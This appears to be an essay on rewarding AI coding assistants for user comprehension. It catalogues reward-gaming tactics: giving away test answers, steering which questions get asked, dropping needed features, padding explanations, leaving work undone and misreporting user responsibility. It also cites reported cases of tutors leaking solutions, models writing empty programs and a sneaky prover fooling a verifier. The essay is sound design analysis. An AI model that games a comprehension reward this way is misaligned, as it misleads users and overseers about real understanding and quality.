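Using the gain instead of the raw score makes no difference when training compares conversations with the same user. If the manager started at 0.2, the gains are 0.1 in A and 0.7 in B, and B still gets the higher reward once w exceeds 0.1. The gain matters when the users differ, because raw scores also reflect what they knew beforehand. A developer can therefore skip the baseline when training on repeated conversations with one simulated user, but probably not when training on real users.

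### Turning the term on and off

If understanding should count only when the user will be responsible for the artifact, the reward needs a switch:

reward = task score − cost + s × w × comprehension

Here s is 1 if the user will be responsible and 0 if not. For a script that the manager runs once and the bookkeeper checks, s is 0 and A scores 0.06 higher than B. When nobody is sure, s can be the probability that the user will be responsible. With w at 0.5, B scores higher if the manager has more than a one-in-five chance of being responsible.

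The assistant shouldn't decide whether the comprehension term is on, because it would learn to choose whichever setting gives the higher reward. In the weighted sum, comprehension can only add to the reward, so the assistant would turn the term on even for a birthday invitation. If the reward is calculated by multiplication or requires a pass mark for comprehension, poor comprehension lowers it. If turning the term off left only task score minus cost, the reward for an unexplained script would rise from 0.30 or zero to 1, and the assistant would learn to claim that the manager had no responsibility for the script.

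Users know their own plans best, but they may say they won't be responsible just to avoid the questions. A separate model could set a default from the request and the artifact, since a script that runs every night and sends emails clearly needs someone to look after it. The user could correct the default if the risk is only theirs. For the dosing sheet, the hospital should set the switch, and the nurse shouldn't be able to turn it off.

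### Ways to raise the score without explaining

An assistant could raise a comprehension score in several ways that leave users no better off. Researchers have documented some of these in related kinds of training, and the rest are inferences from the formulas.

The best-documented shortcut is telling users the answers. The manager should be told about the 1% rule, but an assistant might learn to add that the smallest payment the rule allows for an invoice of 5,000 is 4,950. The manager could then repeat that number without knowing what happens to any other invoice. The tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained without a penalty gave away most solutions, and *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) attributes this to their test, which the simulated student could pass by copying.

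Hiding the test questions and changing their details can remove the reward for giving away the solution, but the assistant may still need a separate reason to stop doing it. *The Assistance Dilemma* used a test on which giving the solution no longer raised the reward, yet a tutor trained without further restrictions still gave it in 61% of dialogues. Its simulated students gained as much as the restricted tutor's, so the score did not discourage giving the solution.

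It would be harder for an assistant to prepare users for delayed questions, but the answers would come later and be less reliable. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review, finds that frequent rewards are easy to learn from but easy to game, while delayed outcomes reflect learning more closely but are noisy. One school project it describes used both kinds of evidence. The system adjusted the difficulty of exercises based on students' interactions with it, and after five months its students did better on an unaided final exam than students who had followed a fixed sequence. A developer could similarly train on immediate questions and use delayed ones as a check.

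Hidden questions still depend on the artifact, so an assistant could influence them by changing what it builds. It might give the invoice script a dozen visible settings, such as the report's title and colours, and explain those. A careless question writer would then ask about colours instead of short payments. This risk is an inference, though the tutor that Scarlatos and colleagues trained did learn to set its students easier steps. An extension task is a good defence, because knowing the colours won't help the manager adapt the script to a new bank. But the task takes far longer than answering a question, and it partly measures the user's general skill.

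### When a simpler artifact is worse

An assistant could also leave out anything that needs explaining. If it dropped the 1% rule and accepted only exact payments, the existing tests would still pass and the manager would fully understand the script without an extra page. This script would beat B under all three scoring methods, with 1.5 in the weighted sum when w is 0.5, and 1 with either the product or the pass mark.

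That may be the right result, since nobody asked for the rule. But if banks deduct charges from transfers, customers who have paid will get reminders.

Something similar has happened with rewards for code quality. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* that a model rewarded only for avoiding faults learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. A reward for comprehension alone could encourage the same behavior, because an empty program is also very easy to understand.

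The defence is to set a minimum standard for the artifact's quality, so that comprehension counts only if the script handles certain cases. Someone has to choose those cases and write the tests, including one for payments that arrive slightly short because of bank charges. A strict standard could also block useful simplification. Agent users whose code had fewer lines understood it better, so a shorter script isn't necessarily worse.

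### Lectures, homework and experienced users

An assistant that doesn't know what the questions will be might try to cover everything. With w at 0.5 and five questions, each right answer adds 0.1 to the reward. An extra page of 600 tokens subtracts 0.06, so it raises the expected reward if it adds more than 0.6 to the expected number of right answers. Nobody has documented this behaviour for a comprehension term, but *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) cites research which found that training on human preferences had improved scores largely by making responses longer. A larger penalty per token would discourage lectures, but also B's page.

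Short, well-placed explanations may work better. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a test of Ivie, a tool that attaches brief explanations to code an AI has just written. Programmers who used it answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65.0% for those who used a chatbot in their editor. This is some of the best evidence that an assistant's explanations can improve understanding, although the tools differed in more than the length of their output. It also suggests that an assistant could raise its comprehension score honestly without writing much.

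An assistant might instead learn to leave work undone, because people usually understand code better when they have written more of it. The penalty on the user's tokens would do little to prevent this. If the manager wrote 300 tokens of the script, the penalty would be 0.03, while a rise of 0.1 in comprehension would add 0.05 to the reward. The developer could raise the penalty, but the assistant would then also avoid asking useful questions, such as whether a payment of 1,985 should settle a bill for 2,000.

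Some people would welcome an assistant that withholds a little help. Balepur and colleagues suggest that when users paste in the task's wording, an agent could ask them to review their code and restate the request in technical terms before it continues. This might suit computer science students, but it would shut out a shop manager who doesn't know those terms. *The Assistance Dilemma* takes its title from Koedinger and Aleven's (2007) name for the underlying problem tutors face, which is that students struggle with too little help and learn nothing if the tutor does the work.

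Finally, a raw comprehension score rewards an assistant for having knowledgeable users. The assistant can't choose its users, but it could learn to send beginners to a professional, and a developer comparing raw scores might keep a version that mostly attracts programmers. This is also an inference. The natural remedy is to measure how much each user's understanding improves, but that requires extra questions and makes the scores noisier.

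### Leaving the decisions to the user

Without asking users anything, a developer could train the assistant to leave important decisions to them. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* for an assistant that suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. Their method, Empower, uses empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens later. Writing a predictable line gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant can write it, but it should stop where the program could go several ways.

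Formally, the empowerment of the programmer's next token is the mutual information between that token and the text that eventually follows, given the text so far. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. It can't exceed the entropy of the next token, which is how unpredictable the token is. Predictable text therefore has low empowerment, and a language model can estimate how predictable a text is. The method has four steps:

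1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of the text that came next.
3. Keep the longest stretch of that text for which −log₂(probability) stays below a threshold, η.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

The model must give the whole stretch a probability of at least about 80% when η is 0.32, but only about 6% when η is 4. Training needs no ratings, tests or questions. Ellis and colleagues used attempts at 4,138 programming problems. A language model, standing in for human programmers, wrote all the attempts.

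They first tested the assistants with a simulated programmer. One version, based on Llama-3.1-8B, more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the best alternative. They also calculated a discounted pass rate, which gives a correct solution a score of

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

and gives an incorrect one zero. Reading B's extra 600 tokens would lower this score by about 6%, much like the penalty of 0.06. Writing costs five times as much per token as reading, so a reward based on this score would discourage an assistant from leaving work to the user. Ellis and colleagues used it only for evaluation.

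Eighteen people then worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant used Empower with η at 4, and the other was the untrained model with its suggestions cut off at 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would rather use the Empower assistant. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person versus 333), and they were roughly half as long. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

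These results concern preferences and editing, not whether participants could explain or change their programs. Still, people who make the main decisions in a program should find those decisions easier to explain, and probably easier to change. Making those decisions does less to protect their ability to verify the program, because a predictable line can still be wrong.

The method also assumes that the user writes code. For the manager, an assistant would have to turn each decision into a question. Even then, it might miss the 1% rule if payment scripts allow small differences so often that the model can predict the rule. A probe would still reveal that the manager didn't know about the rule.

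### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that empowerment should measure whether people can achieve their goals. They propose that an AI consider many goals a person might have, without trying to work out which ones the person really has. For each goal, it estimates the chance that the person will reach it, reduced for delay. With the setting they favour, the person's power is

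power = log₂(sum of the squared chances)

Someone who can choose among four certain outcomes has a power of 2. Suppose the manager might one day want any of four changes to the script, and ignore delay. If the manager has a 50% chance of succeeding at each change, their power is zero, because the squares of the four probabilities add up to 1. With a 90% chance at each, their power is about 1.7.

Among the objectives that can be computed without questioning users, this one comes closest to measuring whether they can maintain an artifact. But if an AI reliably made all four changes on request, the manager's power would be 2 even if the manager understood nothing. People who are happy to leave maintenance to an AI may consider that a strength. Anyone else would need a probe to test whether the manager could ask for the right change and notice a wrong one. The proposal is theoretical so far,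 and Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to a companion paper.

They also combine many people's power in a way that gives more weight to those who have little. A developer who sets a target for average comprehension could borrow this idea. Improving a programmer's nearly perfect understanding would then do little to make up for leaving a manager confused.

### Rewards for readable code

Developers can also reward code that is easy to read and maintain. Yao and colleagues used the weighted sum

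reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

where α sets the balance. Quality is 1 if an automatic analysis finds no faults and 0 otherwise, and code that doesn't run gets −1. To judge maintainability they used MyPy, a tool that checks, for example, whether a Python function states what kind of data it accepts and returns. The largest model they trained, with 7 billion parameters, produced these results on a set of programming problems:

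| Training reward | Passed all tests | Passed the quality check | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Adding the quality term did not reduce this model's correctness, which is encouraging for weighted sums. The danger of rewarding quality alone was much clearer in the smallest model, which passed the quality check 99.8% of the time but passed all the tests only 4.4% of the time.

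But the quality check is weak evidence of whether anyone understands the code. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that only 70 measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Kadam then retested some of the techniques against a simple alternative, generating several programs and keeping the one that a ranking formula scored highest. With the same number of calls to the model, repeatedly correcting code with an analysis tool clearly beat this alternative only on the tool's own count of faults. A language model judge rated the corrected code lower for every model tested.

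Readable code should mostly help people who open the file. Clear names and a simple structure would make the invoice script easier for the programming friend to verify and maintain, but the manager would never see them. Balepur and colleagues conclude that even programmers will need agents to guide them through good code. Testing readers with a probe would provide the independent check that most of these studies lack.

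### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

The closest precedent for training on human understanding is an OpenAI project described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained a model to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right became slower and less accurate as training went on.

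To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues introduced a smaller model, the verifier, which learns to predict whether a solution is correct. In its helpful role, the larger model, the prover, earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates as correct. In its "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rates as correct. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats. Without the sneaky role, the verifier would train on few convincing mistakes, and the prover could easily learn to get wrong solutions past it.

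As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct, but less often correct than those of the model trained only on correctness. The paper calls this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

The size of the verifier matters for a comprehension term. The main results came from verifiers trained with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computation. A much smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to check. A simulated manager who reads code too well could also lead to solutions that are accurate but hard for people to check.

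Second, a reward that counted persuasion only when the answer suited the prover's role trained worse than one that put persuasion first. This is evidence against multiplying reward terms or otherwise making one conditional on another, but it is weak because the settings may have been poor and training with a comprehension term would not involve a sneaky role.

Third, rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier produced no clear improvement in people's judgments, although the researchers acknowledge flaws in this pilot study. An assistant rewarded when users feel they understand would have much the same incentive to seem clear.

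Kirchner and colleagues used a single set of fairly easy problems with known answers. They suggested that one model could find the solution and another rewrite it for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries this by training a separate "translator" to turn a fixed model's solutions into a form that is easier to check. The paper reports more legible solutions with no loss of accuracy, but leaves tests with people to future work.

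A developer could divide the work on the invoice script in the same way. One model would write the script and earn reward only for its quality, and a second would explain it and earn reward for how well the manager understands it. The second model couldn't drop the 1% rule to make the script easier to explain. But the first would have no reason to avoid needless complexity, and the second might have to guess why the first had added the rule.

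Prover-verifier training mainly protects people's ability to check a solution. The 2024 experiments had people judge whether a solution was right, but did not test whether they could explain it or adapt it to a new problem. A manager could similarly approve a correct list of paid invoices while wrongly believing that the script looks up each bank's charges. Asking the manager what happens when a customer simply pays 15 too little would expose that mistake.
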